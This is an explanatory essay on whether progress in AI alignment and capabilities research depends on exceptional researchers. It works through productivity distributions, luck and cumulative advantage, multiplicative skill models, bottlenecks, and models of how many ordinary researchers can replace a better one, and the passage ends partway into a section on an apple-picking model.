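# Does progress in AI alignment and capabilities depend on exceptional researchers? Ability, bottleneck skills and enhancement

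## What "returns to researcher ability" means

Returns to researcher ability are the amount by which research output rises when a researcher's ability rises and everything else, such as staff, money and computing power, stays the same. They matter to funders and artificial intelligence (AI) laboratories deciding whether to spend a fixed budget on one exceptional researcher or several good ones. They also matter to those who hope to make people more intelligent and want to know which kinds of research would speed up if more able people did them, and by how much. Relevant work is spread across economics, organisational psychology, the study of expert performance, scientometrics (the statistical study of science) and physics, often with little contact between the fields, according to *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), a summary of the evidence by the careers-advice organisation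 80,000 Hours.

Capabilities research makes AI systems able to do more. One example is GPT, the language model that OpenAI produced in 2018. It came a year after Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design GPT is built on, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. Alignment research aims to make AI systems safely pursue what their developers or users intend. The 2023 essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* praises one such project, a prototype for detecting whether a language model is being honest. The method is unsupervised, which means that nobody has to mark the model's answers as true or false. It might therefore keep working if AI systems one day give answers too complicated for people to check, and researchers can already test it on current models.

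People disagree about what counts as alignment work. The 2026 post *PSA* claims that almost nobody works directly on aligning superintelligent systems, meaning systems far more capable than any human. One commenter estimated that a few hundred people work directly on alignment, counting those who research how to supervise and understand existing models.

Researcher ability became a topic in arguments about AI because skilled people seemed scarce. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* compared about 300 alignment researchers with perhaps 100,000 people in machine learning, and suggested that OpenAI would gladly hire more alignment researchers if more great researchers worked on the problem. The field has grown since. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates about 600 full-time equivalents in technical safety work, twice its author's figure for 2022, though readers suspected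 an undercount. In March 2026 the columnist Parmy Olson published an outside firm's estimate of 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. All but xAI called the estimate too low, according to Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?* Other writers considered human intelligence amplification as well as hiring. The term covers any method that makes living or future people more intelligent than they would otherwise have been. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), an essay in favour of amplification, reports that Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writings started much of modern alignment research, hopes that much smarter people could solve alignment if the world first delayed advanced AI. Its sequel, *HIA and X-risk part 2*, collects reasons to fear that amplification would help capabilities research more than alignment research.

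### Three questions

The claim that research depends on a few exceptional researchers can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Once we decide what to count as output, we can use records of finished work to measure how much researchers differ. Daniel and Todd reviewed such records for many occupations in *How much does performance differ between people?* and found that the top 1% of people account for anywhere from 4% to over 80% of the total. Among companies funded by the start-up investor Y Combinator, the top 0.5% made up more than two thirds of the total market value.

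Daniel and Todd distinguish ex post performance, which is actual output, including the effects of luck, from ex ante performance, which is the output a well-informed judge could have predicted. The two can differ greatly. In a lottery, for example, a handful of tickets win nearly all the money, even though every ticket had the same chance. Employers hire people for their future work, so differences in output that come from luck don't help them choose.

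Prediction can also succeed in part. A commenter on Daniel and Todd's post pointed to a Canadian programme that rates inventions for a small fee. Many inventors went ahead despite a bad rating, so the ratings could be checked against results. Of the inventions with the highest rating, 55% succeeded commercially, while none with the lowest rating did. Another reader noticed that the raters could pick out roughly the top 2% but were poor at distinguishing the next tier. The programme's figures also record only whether an invention succeeded, so they don't show whether the raters could have spotted the very largest successes. The figures also concern inventions, whereas a laboratory has to judge people.

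More researchers can make up for lower ability on some problems but not on others. Suppose one researcher produces five times as much as a good colleague. If results add up, five good colleagues can replace her, and the choice depends on cost. If the problem needs an idea that none of the five would have had, adding more colleagues like them won't solve it. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, in a reply to a reader, gives two extreme examples: the Apollo programme, which took about 400,000 people, and the law of universal gravitation, which took one, Newton.

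One of Daniel and Todd's readers imagined an in-between case, in which a funder passes over the best scientist for a slightly weaker one. The weaker scientist's work is probably not much worse, and the best scientist may end up using it anyway. Even if the best scientist would have collected 1,000 more citations, it hardly follows that the funder should have paid 1,000 times more.

Any combination of answers is possible. If researchers differ enormously but nobody can tell in advance which of them will do well, a funder does best to back many people cheaply. Even if a good interview can reveal the differences, a laboratory might get the same results from a larger team of ordinary members. For someone interested in enhancement, the question is instead how a given person's output changes when that person's ability increases.

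### Ability, output and pay

Ability is what the researcher brings to the work. Psychologists can measure one part of it most easily, intelligence as IQ tests capture it. Test makers set the average score at 100 and the standard deviation (SD), the usual unit of spread, at 15 points. On a bell curve, about one person in 44 scores at least 2 SD above the average (130), and about one in 740 scores at least 3 SD above it (145). *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* extends these estimates to one in a billion at 6 SD and one in a trillion at 7 SD. Those extreme figures come from the bell curve formula, and no test could confirm them because fewer than ten billion people are alive.

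IQ points rank people and have no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean one and a half times the intelligence of a score of 100. For the same reason "30 times abler" has no meaning on the IQ scale. It acquires one only through output: a researcher is 30 times abler in this sense if she would produce 30 times as much with the same resources. Returns to ability therefore usually take the form of a multiplier per SD. If each SD multiplies output by $r$, a researcher $a$ SDs above the average produces

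$$Y = Y_0 \, r^{a}$$

where $Y_0$ is the output of a researcher of average ability. *HIA and X-risk part 2* has gains of 30 or 50 IQ points in mind when it discusses strong amplification. A gain of 30 points is 2 SD, which raises output 2.25 times if $r$ is 1.5 and ninefold if $r$ is 3. Nothing guarantees that $r$ stays the same along the whole scale, or that it is the same for alignment as for capabilities work.

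IQ leaves out much of what researchers need. AI researchers often mention research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. Suppose two equally quick programmers each run ten experiments a month, and three of the first programmer's experiments turn out to matter but only one of the second's does. Their useful output differs threefold, though an IQ test might not tell them apart. Gains in one skill can also be cancelled by a bottleneck skill, which is a required skill whose low level limits output however high the others are.

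The programmers' ten experiments depend on experiment compute, the computing power a laboratory has for testing research ideas. Compute is one of the inputs that must stay fixed in a fair comparison of people, and in AI it varies a great deal. According to Transformer, a handful of graphics processors (GPUs) could train a language model less than a decade ago, while a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000. A researcher who moves from a university to a large laboratory may produce far more without becoming more able.

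Output also differs from the credit it earns. 80,000 Hours points out that citations could be concentrated among a few people even if scientific ability were not, because authors tend to cite papers that are already widely cited.

Pay is an even less direct measure of ability. A reader of Daniel and Todd recalled a 1981 paper, *The Economics of Superstars*, about markets in which being slightly better brings a huge reward. Almost nobody buys the tenth-best economics textbook, so a publisher should want the best author it can find, whereas a local landscaping firm can do without the world's best landscaper. A very high salary may therefore reflect a small difference in ability in a market where being the best is worth a lot of money. It also depends on how many employers are competing for the same person.

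### Heavy tails

A distribution is heavy-tailed when a small share of people accounts for a large share of the total. A distribution can have high variance, meaning that people typically lie far from the average, without being heavy-tailed. For example, if half of a group produces no papers and the other half produces two each, everyone is one paper away from the average of one, but the top 1% produces only 2% of the papers.

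Daniel and Todd advise against treating "heavy-tailed" as a yes-or-no property. The share of output that comes from the top 1% is more informative than the label, because a distribution can be heavy-tailed and still give the top 1% a small share. Mathematicians class every log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, as heavy-tailed. A reader who simulated several of them, in a comment under *How much does performance differ between people*, found that the top 1% held 9.5% of the total when the logarithm had a variance of 1, but only 2.2% when the variance was 0.1. The second figure is lower than the 3 to 3.7% that Daniel and Todd report for less complex jobs such as cook or mail carrier, where performance looked like a bell curve.

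### What a 30% share for the top 1% leaves open

If 1,000 researchers together collect 100,000 citations in a decade, and the ten most cited collect 30,000 of them, those ten average 3,000 each. The other 990 share 70,000, or about 71 each. The top 1% therefore have, on average, 30 times the overall mean of 100 citations and about 42 times the mean for the other 990.

Luck alone could produce this record. Suppose all 1,000 researchers are equally able, and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of a hit that brings 3,000 citations, while everyone else gets 71. About ten will have hits, even though all 1,000 had the same expected total of about 100 citations at the start of the decade.

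Cumulative advantage could also produce it. If ten researchers who are no more able than their peers happen to get early attention, later authors cite them because their names are familiar, which makes them better known and brings them more citations.

Or the cause could be resources. Suppose the top ten are one and a half times as able as the rest and each has 28 times the staff and compute. If output rises in proportion to both ability and resources, each of them produces 42 times as much as each of the others.

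| Cause of the record | What the top ten would produce, relative to the rest, with equal resources and no famous name | Their share of citations in the next decade |
|---|---|---|
| Luck | the same | about 1% |
| Cumulative advantage | the same | about 30% |
| Resources | 1.5 times as much | about 30% |
| Ability | 42 times as much | about 30% |

If success were pure luck, a second decade of records would show it, because the researchers who did best in the first decade would on average do no better than others in the second. But those records would not separate the effect of ability from that of fame or resources, since all three can persist. Past success may therefore predict future success very well and still be weak evidence of what a rise in ability would do.

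Real records presumably mix all four causes, and the estimated effect of ability depends a good deal on the mix. Suppose that citations follow a log-normal distribution and the top 1% of researchers hold 30% of them. The logarithm of citations then has an SD of about 1.8. If ability alone produced that spread, each SD of ability would multiply output by $e^{1.8}$, or about 6. If ability instead accounted for a quarter of the variance in the logarithm, and luck and resources unrelated to ability accounted for the rest, the multiplier would drop to $e^{0.9}$, or about 2.5. A funder who could measure ability perfectly and picked the ablest 1% before anyone had published would then be backing researchers who go on to receive about 8% of all citations, compared with 30% for the 1% who turn out to be most cited. The quarter is an invented figure, and estimating the real one requires evidence from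 outside the output record, such as test scores from before a career began, or what happened when people lost or gained colleagues and equipment for reasons unrelated to their talent.

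## How several required skills combine into research output

The formula $Y = Y_0 r^a$ represents ability as one number, but research usually takes several skills, and a researcher can be strong in some and weak in others. How much her output rises when one skill improves depends on how the skills combine.

A researcher might need four skills: finding a question, designing the experiment, writing the code and explaining the result. If her current output and her level in each skill are all scored as 1, doubling her coding skill could double her output, raise it by a quarter or a seventh, or leave it unchanged, depending on the rule that combines the skills.

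### Sums and products

The simplest rule adds the skills up. If output is their average,

$$Y = \frac{x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4}{4}$$

then doubling one skill gives $5/4$, or 1.25 times the output. Under this rule any skill can make up for any other, and a researcher who cannot code at all loses only a quarter of her output. That might describe someone with four unrelated duties. It is a poor description of a single paper that needs all four skills.

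A second rule multiplies them:

$$Y = x_1 \, x_2 \, x_3 \, x_4$$

Doubling any one skill now doubles output, and a zero anywhere brings output to zero.

The physicist William Shockley used the product to explain why scientists' output differs so much. In *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, Shockley (1957) counted publications and found that some people published at least fifty times as fast as others. He noted that people differ far less in simpler acts, such as running a mile. An ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, summarises his explanation. To publish a paper, a scientist has to clear eight hurdles: think of a good problem, work on it, recognise a worthwhile result, decide when to stop and write up, write adequately, profit from criticism, submit the paper, and persist in making the changes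 the journal requires. If $p_i$ is a scientist's chance of clearing hurdle $i$, the rate of publication is proportional to $p_1 p_2 \cdots p_8$. Someone who is 50% better than average at every hurdle publishes about 26 times as much as the average scientist ($1.5^8 \approx 26$).

Shockley later promoted eugenics, and the ecologist traces his later views to the 1957 paper. Whether the arithmetic of the hurdles is correct does not depend on those views.

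When output is the product of several skills, doubling any one of them doubles output, but adding a fixed amount helps most when it goes to the weakest skill. Suppose the researcher's coding is at 0.25 and her other three skills are at 1, so her output is 0.25. Adding 0.25 to her coding doubles her output, while adding 0.25 to any other skill raises it by only a quarter. This is why the ecologist, when he worries about his productivity, asks which hurdle is holding him back most. One of his readers suggested that it can even help to get worse at something you do well. If the researcher let her writing slip from 1 to 0.75 and used the time to bring her coding up to 0.5, her output would rise from 0.25 to 0.375.

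### Chains of steps that can each fail

The economist Michael Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, applied a product to work in which one mistake can ruin the whole. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because cold weather made one kind, the O-ring seals, malfunction. Kremer defines a worker's skill $q$ as the share of the product's maximum value that one can expect to survive after the worker has done the task. A $q$ of 0.95 could mean a 5% chance of ruining everything, or a certain loss of 5% of the value. If a project has $n$ steps and the researcher has the same $q$ at each, then

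$$\text{expected success} = q^n$$

On a ten-step project, a researcher with a 90% chance of success at each step succeeds 35% of the time, and one with a 95% chance succeeds 60% of the time. The better researcher is less than 6% more reliable at each step but finishes 72% more projects. On a project with 100 steps, she would succeed more than 200 times as often, although both would nearly always fail. Reliability therefore matters more on longer projects, and Kremer shows that firms with higher-skilled workers would choose products with more tasks for this reason.

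Unlike Shockley's arithmetic, the O-ring rule also limits how much greater ability can raise output. Since $q$ can't exceed 1, a researcher whose $q$ is 0.95 on each of ten steps can raise her output by at most 67%.

The time needed per successful project depends on when workers notice a mistake. Kremer considers a variant in which they notice a failed stage immediately and do no more work on it. If each of the ten steps takes a day, the time per successful project is as follows.

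| When a step fails | Days per success at 0.90 | Days per success at 0.95 | Advantage of the better researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The mistake shows only at the end | 28.7 | 16.7 | 1.72 times |
| She notices at once and starts the project again | 18.7 | 13.4 | 1.39 times |
| She notices at once and repeats only that step | 11.1 | 10.5 | 1.06 times |

Under the O-ring rule, ability has high returns when errors stay hidden, as when nobody questions a wrong assumption until the study is over, but low returns when a quick test exposes each error, as when code fails to run.

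The number of steps also depends partly on how the work is described. Kremer notes that a waiter's whole job could be scored as a single task at 0.97, or split into orders, serving and payment at roughly 0.99 each. The same is true of Shockley's hurdles. Readers of the ecologist's post wanted to split "work on it" into finding money, setting up the experiment and analysing the data, and to add a hurdle for abandoning a project that isn't making progress. If Shockley had listed four hurdles, a scientist 50% better at each would have come out 5 times as productive, not 26. The figure of 26 should therefore be read as an illustration of how advantages compound, not as an estimate.

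A model that multiplies people's skills also predicts who will work together. Suppose two laboratories each need two people, and two of the four candidates have a $q$ of 0.9 while the other two have a $q$ of 0.5. Pairing like with like gives a total output of $0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06$, while mixing them gives $0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90$. A laboratory that already has skilled people therefore gains most from hiring another and can outbid the rest, so Kremer expects people of similar skill to end up together. If he is right, the publication record of someone at a strong laboratory partly reflects her colleagues' skill.

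A shortage of one skill also lowers the value of the others. Kremer calculates that if everyone in an economy became half as good at two of the required tasks, production would fall by 75%. The gain from getting better at any other task would also fall by 75%, so people would have less reason to train for it.

### Bottlenecks and Amdahl's law

In a product, enough coding skill can compensate for any other weakness short of zero. Under stricter rules it can't. The strictest makes output equal to the lowest skill:

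$$Y = \min(x_1, x_2, x_3, x_4)$$

When all four skills start at 1, doubling one changes nothing, because the other three still hold output at 1.

Between the product and the minimum lies a rule that computer scientists use for the speed of a machine with several parts. Suppose the researcher writes papers alone and spends one week on each of the four stages, so that a paper takes four weeks. If she doubles her coding speed, the paper takes three and a half weeks, and her output rises by a factor of $4/3.5$, or 1.14. If coding took no time at all, the paper would still take three weeks, and her output would rise by a factor of 1.33. No improvement in coding can take her beyond that. Amdahl's law is the general statement. If a stage takes up a share $p$ of the time and becomes $s$ times faster, then

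$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

With $p = 1/4$, the speed-up approaches $1/0.75 = 1.33$ as $s$ grows without limit. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, points out that this is a weighted harmonic mean of the speeds of the parts. For four equal skills it is

$$Y = \frac{4}{\frac{1}{x_1} + \frac{1}{x_2} + \frac{1}{x_3} + \frac{1}{x_4}}$$

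Now suppose that four specialists share the work, one at each stage, and none of them can do another's job. The laboratory produces one paper a week. If the coder becomes twice as fast, she finishes early and waits, and output stays the same. So output from the same work can follow either the harmonic mean or the minimum of the four speeds, depending on whether time saved at one stage can be used at the others.

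A single formula contains most of these rules:

$$Y = \left(\frac{x_1^{\theta} + x_2^{\theta} + x_3^{\theta} + x_4^{\theta}}{4}\right)^{1/\theta}$$

It gives the ordinary average when $\theta$ is 1 and the harmonic mean when $\theta$ is $-1$. As $\theta$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, which is the fourth root of the product, and as $\theta$ falls towards minus infinity it becomes the minimum. Economists call this the constant-elasticity form because the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another, equals $1/(1-\theta)$ whatever the skill levels are. The elasticity is infinite for the average, 1 for the geometric mean, one half for the harmonic mean and zero for the minimum.

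The table shows the factor by which output changes under each rule, for a researcher with four equal skills and for one whose coding is at 0.25 while her other skills are at 1.

| Rule | Double one of four equal skills | Unlimited gain in one of four equal skills | Double the weak skill | Double one of the strong skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($\theta = 1$) | 1.25 | no limit | 1.08 | 1.31 |
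| Pure product | 2 | no limit | 2 | 2 |
| Geometric mean ($\theta \to 0$) | 1.19 | no limit | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| Harmonic mean ($\theta = -1$) | 1.14 | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.08 |
| Minimum ($\theta \to -\infty$) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

A researcher with uneven skills should work on what she already does well if her output is the average of her skills, but on her weakest skill if it is their harmonic mean or minimum.

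The formula does not include the pure product. If all four skills double, every rule in the family doubles output, while the product multiplies it by 16. Shockley's factor of 26 comes from this more-than-proportional growth. Had he taken the geometric mean of the eight factors, a scientist 50% better at each would have been 50% more productive. Someone who calls research "multiplicative" may mean that each skill depends on the others to be useful, or that output grows faster than skill does, and evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other.

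The choice of rule affects $r$, the multiplier per SD. Suppose one SD of intelligence makes a researcher 20% better at each of the four skills. Then $r$ is 1.2 under any of the means and $1.2^4$, or 2.07, under the product. If intelligence helps with only two of the four, $r$ falls to 1.44 under the product, 1.09 under the harmonic mean, and 1 (no effect) under the minimum.

### Why products give heavy tails

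When many independent quantities of similar size add up, the total tends to follow a bell curve. When many independent factors multiply, the logarithm of the product tends to follow a bell curve, because it is the sum of the factors' logarithms. The product itself is then log-normal, and if the factors vary enough, a few people account for much of the total output.

Suppose research takes eight independent skills, and a person one SD above the average in any of them is 35% better at it. If output is the average of the eight, the top 1% of researchers produce about 1.3% of the total. If output is the product, they produce about 7%. For them to produce 30%, one SD would have to make a person about 90% better at each skill. If, instead of the skills being independent, the same people were best at all eight, 25% per SD would be enough, because nobody's strengths and weaknesses would cancel out.

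Heavy-tailed output doesn't show that skills multiply, because luck and cumulative advantage also produce heavy tails. A product of skills is one possible explanation. Shockley's counts do look log-normal, and Kremer notes that his own model turns a symmetrical spread of skill into a lopsided spread of income like the one economists observe. But 80,000 Hours points out that if output is intelligence plus luck, a heavy tail in luck gives output a heavy tail, even though the two are added rather than multiplied. And if the attention a scientist receives grows by some percentage each year, her total after twenty years is a product of twenty growth factors, none of which has to be a skill. Several readers of the ecologist's post raised this objection. He replied that feedback might be the true answer, but he hoped it wasn't, because the hurdle model was more hopeful and more useful to him.

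The hurdles don't have to be abilities either. A scientist's chances $p_i$ are characteristics of hers if they stay the same from paper to paper, but if they depend on which referee or research question she happens to get, their product reflects luck, which tends to even out over a career.

A better test would measure the skills separately and check whether improving one raises output more for people who are strong in the others. It does if output is the product of the skills, or any mean of them except the ordinary average. Researchers have used publication records to run a similar test on teams, asking whether a paper's success tracks its strongest or its weakest author.

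### One person and a whole population

The discussion so far covers what a given researcher gains from improving a skill. A funder or government might instead ask how many people can do a certain kind of research at all, and the answer can be quite different.

Suppose the research requires three independent skills, and 1 person in 100 reaches the necessary threshold for each. Then 1 person in a million qualifies ($1/100 \times 1/100 \times 1/100$). In a population of a million, 10,000 people have the first skill, about 100 have the first and second, and about one has all three, while nearly 300 have exactly two of the three.

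If the third skill becomes ten times more common, so that 1 person in 10 has it, the number of potential researchers rises from about one per million people to about ten. Almost everyone who gains the skill still doesn't qualify, because they lack at least one of the other two. If all three skills became ten times more common, 1 person in 1,000 would qualify, a thousandfold increase.

Training in mathematics, for example, can therefore multiply the number of capable researchers while doing nothing for most of the people trained.

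Skills are often correlated, which changes both the number of qualified people and the gain from spreading one skill. In *The number of exceptional people*, Gignac (2025) estimated how many people score at least 2 SD above the average on intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability, the three traits he considers most important for success in life. If the traits were independent, about 12 people in a million would. When he simulated 20 million people using correlations from earlier studies, about 85 in a million did. Nearly all of the increase comes from the correlation of 0.42 between conscientiousness and emotional stability, because intelligence was almost unrelated to either. Only one of the 20 million simulated people scored at least 3 SD above the average on all three traits.

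The traits he considers are not a list of research skills, and the simulation assumes that they follow a bell curve even far from the average. But the near-zero correlations for intelligence still matter, because if research depends on conscientiousness as well as intelligence, choosing people by intelligence alone will leave their conscientiousness largely to chance.

When skills are correlated, more people have all of them, but making one skill more common increases their number by a smaller factor. In the three-skill example, if each pair of skills has a correlation of 0.5 and the scores follow a joint bell curve, about 370 people in a million qualify instead of one. If everyone then improves by about one SD in the third skill, that skill again becomes ten times more common, but the number of qualified people rises only to about 970 in a million. That is less than three times as many,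 compared with ten times as many when the skills were independent. The increase is smaller because more than a quarter of the people with the first two skills already had the third.

Real thresholds are rarely this sharp. A person slightly below one might still do useful work, but more slowly, in which case the smoother rules above apply.

### Dividing the work

A team doesn't need any one member to have every skill. In the example with independent skills, only one person in a million has all three, but 10,000 have each, so they could form thousands of three-person teams with every skill. The number of teams is then limited by how many people have the rarest skill, rather than how many have all three. If only 100 people in the million had the third skill, about 100 teams could form, and teaching more people the first skill would not produce any more teams.

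One reader of Shockley's list proposed using the hurdles to choose collaborators, so that someone with good ideas who writes badly would look for a good writer. Another thought that social skill might make up for almost any other weakness, since a person who collaborates well can get help from others. That would make collaboration a further hurdle, and one that would be hard to delegate.

Teams can also relax the O-ring rule by checking each other's work. Kremer assumes that two mediocre workers can't replace a good one within a single chain of tasks, as with advertising copywriters, chefs and quarterbacks. This is less likely to hold if one worker can find another's mistakes. If a step fails 10% of the time and a second person catches and fixes nine in ten of the mistakes, the failure rate drops to 1%. Jones expects people to add such checks wherever a single error can spoil the result.

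Division of labour works when people can tell one another what they need. A biologist can ask a statistician to analyse a data set because both know what a finished analysis looks like. Choosing a research question is harder to divide. Suppose a theorist knows that measuring an effect would settle an important dispute, and an engineer knows a cheap way to measure it. If the theorist assumes the measurement is impossible and the engineer has never heard of the dispute, neither has a reason to ask the other. Someone who knew both things would see the experiment at once. Two people can sometimes find it by talking for long enough, but they do so by learning parts of each other's fields, until one of them knows both things.

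The same limit applies to checking work. A person who can't follow a colleague's work can't tell whether it is right, so a team of narrow specialists may have every skill it needs and still miss an error that takes knowledge of two specialities to spot.

Jones's earlier research suggests that such combinations are getting rarer. As knowledge accumulates, each person can learn a smaller share of it, so researchers specialise more narrowly. He calls this the burden of knowledge. He thinks AI might have an advantage here, because a system that has learned many fields could notice combinations that are too hard for people to find. The same reasoning suggests that learning faster would help a researcher more than doing a task faster when she could delegate that task.

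### How far intelligence can speed up research

Jones's 2025 model combines these ideas. He starts from a question Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, asked in 2024 about how much being smarter helps with a task and what limits performance once intelligence is abundant. Jones had AI systems in mind, but the mathematics applies to people too.

In the model, research consists of many tasks, and progress is a constant-elasticity average of how much of each task gets done, with $\theta$ below zero. People can do every task. Machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some of them. A laboratory has a fixed budget and spends it on people and machines in whatever way produces the fastest progress. Suppose that the tasks which take up a share $s$ of its spending become $\lambda$ times more productive. After the laboratory has moved its money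 around to make the best of this, progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\eta = \left[(1-s) + s\,\lambda^{-b}\right]^{-1/b}, \qquad b = \frac{\theta}{\theta - 1}$$

As $\theta$ falls towards minus infinity, $b$ approaches 1 and the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with shares of spending instead of shares of time. When $\theta$ is $-1$, $b$ is one half, and the limits are looser because the laboratory can change the mix of tasks as well as move the money it has saved. In the four-skill example, doubling one skill would then multiply output by 1.16 instead of 1.14, and an unlimited gain in that skill would multiply it by 1.78 instead of 1.33. A researcher who can move her hours between tasks should expect to do somewhat better than Amdahl's law allows, but her gains are still limited.

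According to official statistics, wages make up about two thirds of research spending. With $\theta$ at $-1$, Jones finds that progress would speed up only 2.25 times if machines became infinitely productive at all the tasks they now do. If AI does half of those tasks and laboratory equipment does the rest, making only the AI infinitely productive would speed up progress 1.44 times.

Widening the range of tasks that machines do has a much larger effect. If infinitely capable machines also took over a quarter of the tasks that people now do, progress could speed up by a factor of 4, or by a factor of 225 if they took over 90%. A tenfold speed-up requires them to take over about half of people's current tasks, however capable they are at the tasks they already do.

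The same formula can be applied to human ability. If researchers became twice as productive at everything they do, with pay unchanged, $s$ would be two thirds and progress would speed up about 1.54 times. If only half of their work, measured by cost, improved this much, progress would speed up 1.23 times, and further improvement in that half could never raise the speedup above 2.25 times. The number of tasks an improvement reaches can therefore matter more than its size, for people as well as machines.

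These results depend heavily on $\theta$. Jones takes its value mainly from a 2019 study he wrote with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated $\theta$ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below zero in every field and about $-1$ in the median field. They are based on differences between the people on a team. Jones thinks the same principles apply to tasks, which is plausible, but the estimates provide little direct evidence of how skills combine within one researcher.

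Jones also argues from experience that vastly improving one task is not enough to greatly speed up a whole field. A computer can invert in a minute a large matrix that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, but economics has not advanced millions of times faster. Telescopes and microscopes improve on the human eye almost without limit, but the fields that use them have not sped up to match. AlphaFold, the AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, has not by itself made drug design much faster.

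The argument is good evidence against the ordinary average and against any rule without a ceiling. It is less useful for choosing between, for example, a $\theta$ of $-1$ and one of $-3$, since both predict a modest effect when a single task improves. Jones's model also allows for a rival explanation, that discoveries may get harder to make as a field advances. In that case, better tools could have helped a great deal even though the rate of progress stayed about the same.

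Jones expects greater intelligence to speed up some fields more than others. In pure mathematics and software design, thinking makes up nearly all of the work, so greater intelligence could speed up almost every task. In drug development and particle physics, much of the time and money goes on experiments that a cleverer researcher would still have to run. AI research involves a great deal of software, but its experiments also need computing power. How much this limits progress depends on how far researchers and compute can substitute for each other.

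## When more researchers can replace better ones

Whether several good researchers can replace an exceptional one depends on how researchers find ideas, and people who model research make very different assumptions about that.

### The best of many draws

Suppose the quality of each attempt at a problem is an independent draw from a bell curve, and only the best attempt counts. The best of 10 attempts is on average 1.5 SD above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 SD above, and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 SD above. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the last: 0.97 SD from 10 to 100, 0.73 from 100 to 1,000, and 0.61 from 1,000 to 10,000.

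Chen and Tyler (1999) found a close approximation for the expected best of $n$ draws:

$$E_n \approx \Phi^{-1}\left(0.5264^{1/n}\right)$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a percentile into a distance from the mean in SDs. The web page *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* also gives a simple upper limit, $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$. Doubling that limit requires raising $n$ to the fourth power, for example from 10 to 10,000. Even with ten billion draws, the expected best is 6.4 SD above the mean.

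The same figures describe talent pools if each draw is a person. The most able of 1,000 applicants should be about 3.2 SD above the applicants' average, but the laboratory still has to find that person. If it hires the top scorer on a test that correlates at 0.5 with research ability, the new researcher will be only 1.6 SD above the mean on average. It would do nearly as well choosing from ten applicants if it could observe their ability directly.

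The falling rate of return also depends on the bell curve. Economist Tom Cunningham's draft essay on innovation, *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, summarises how the gains from more draws depend on the shape of the distribution, which Samuel Kortum studied in 1997. If there is a best possible result, progress eventually stops. If very good results become rarer at an exponential rate, each tenfold increase in draws adds the same amount to the best result. If results follow a Pareto distribution, which has a much heavier tail, the best result grows as a power of $n$, so a hundred times as many draws might find something ten times as good, and another hundredfold increase would do the same. Heavy tails in the value of ideas are therefore a reason to make more attempts, whoever makes them.

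When attempts are independent draws, enough ordinary researchers can always replace a better one, but harder problems require more of them. Suppose the better researcher's attempts are on average 1 SD above those of her colleagues. She succeeds 7 times as often as one of them on a problem that takes an attempt 2 SD above their average, and 43 times as often on a problem that takes 4 SD.

### How many freshmen equal Alec Radford?

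Many forecasts of AI progress use a growth model that the economist Charles Jones (not the Benjamin Jones of the previous section) published in 1995. The model combines all research effort into a single number $R$, and at any level of technology, progress is proportional to $R^{\lambda}$. If $R$ is the number of researchers times their average productivity, ten researchers with a productivity of 1 produce as much progress as one with a productivity of 10.

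In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that enough first-year computer science students would then do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Economists call the exponent $\lambda$ the stepping-on-toes parameter. A value below 1 means that people working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, doubling $R$ raises progress by only 41%. This doesn't remove the problem, because the exponent applies to total effort and so reduces the gain from better researchers exactly as much as the gain from more of them. That seems wrong if duplication happens between people, since one very productive researcher knows what she has already tried. If the penalty applied only to the number of researchers, then with $\lambda$ at 0.5 it would take 100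 ordinary researchers, not 10, to match someone ten times as productive.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough estimate of the rate at which quantity can replace quality in AI systems. It treats their research labour as $C^{\gamma}K$, where $K$ is the computing power available to run them and $C$ is their capability. $C$ is derived from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines results from many tests. Earlier work on trading training compute for running compute implies a $\gamma$ of about 0.15 to 0.3. Scoring one point higher on the index would then be worth as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the weaker system. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the estimate is out of date and comes from dividing results from two studies that used different tasks and models. The formula also implies that enough copies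 can make up for any difference in capability, which is the feature Tadepalli objects to.

Tadepalli instead divides research into tasks, and distinguishes the share of tasks an AI system can do at all from how cheaply it does them. His model concerns AI, but we can also apply it to junior and senior researchers. Suppose seniors can do every task and juniors can do a share $\alpha$ of them. With unlimited juniors, research output could rise to at most

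$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

times what the seniors would produce alone, where $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Tadepalli's main estimate of $\sigma$ is 0.61. If juniors can do half the tasks, the limit is about 5.9 times. If they can do a fifth, it is about 1.8 times. When no task can make up for another, so that $\sigma$ is zero, the limits fall to 2 and 1.25.

Juniors can therefore be very useful without being able to replace seniors. Tadepalli still assumes that more researchers can make up for less able ones within a single task, which he considers more reasonable than assuming this for research as a whole. The assumption fits tasks such as running a standard test on many models better than it fits choosing what to test.

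### Picking apples

In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, compare ideas to apples on a tree. In the model, human researchers can reach every apple, but AI agents can reach only the lower ones. We can use the same model to compare senior and junior researchers.

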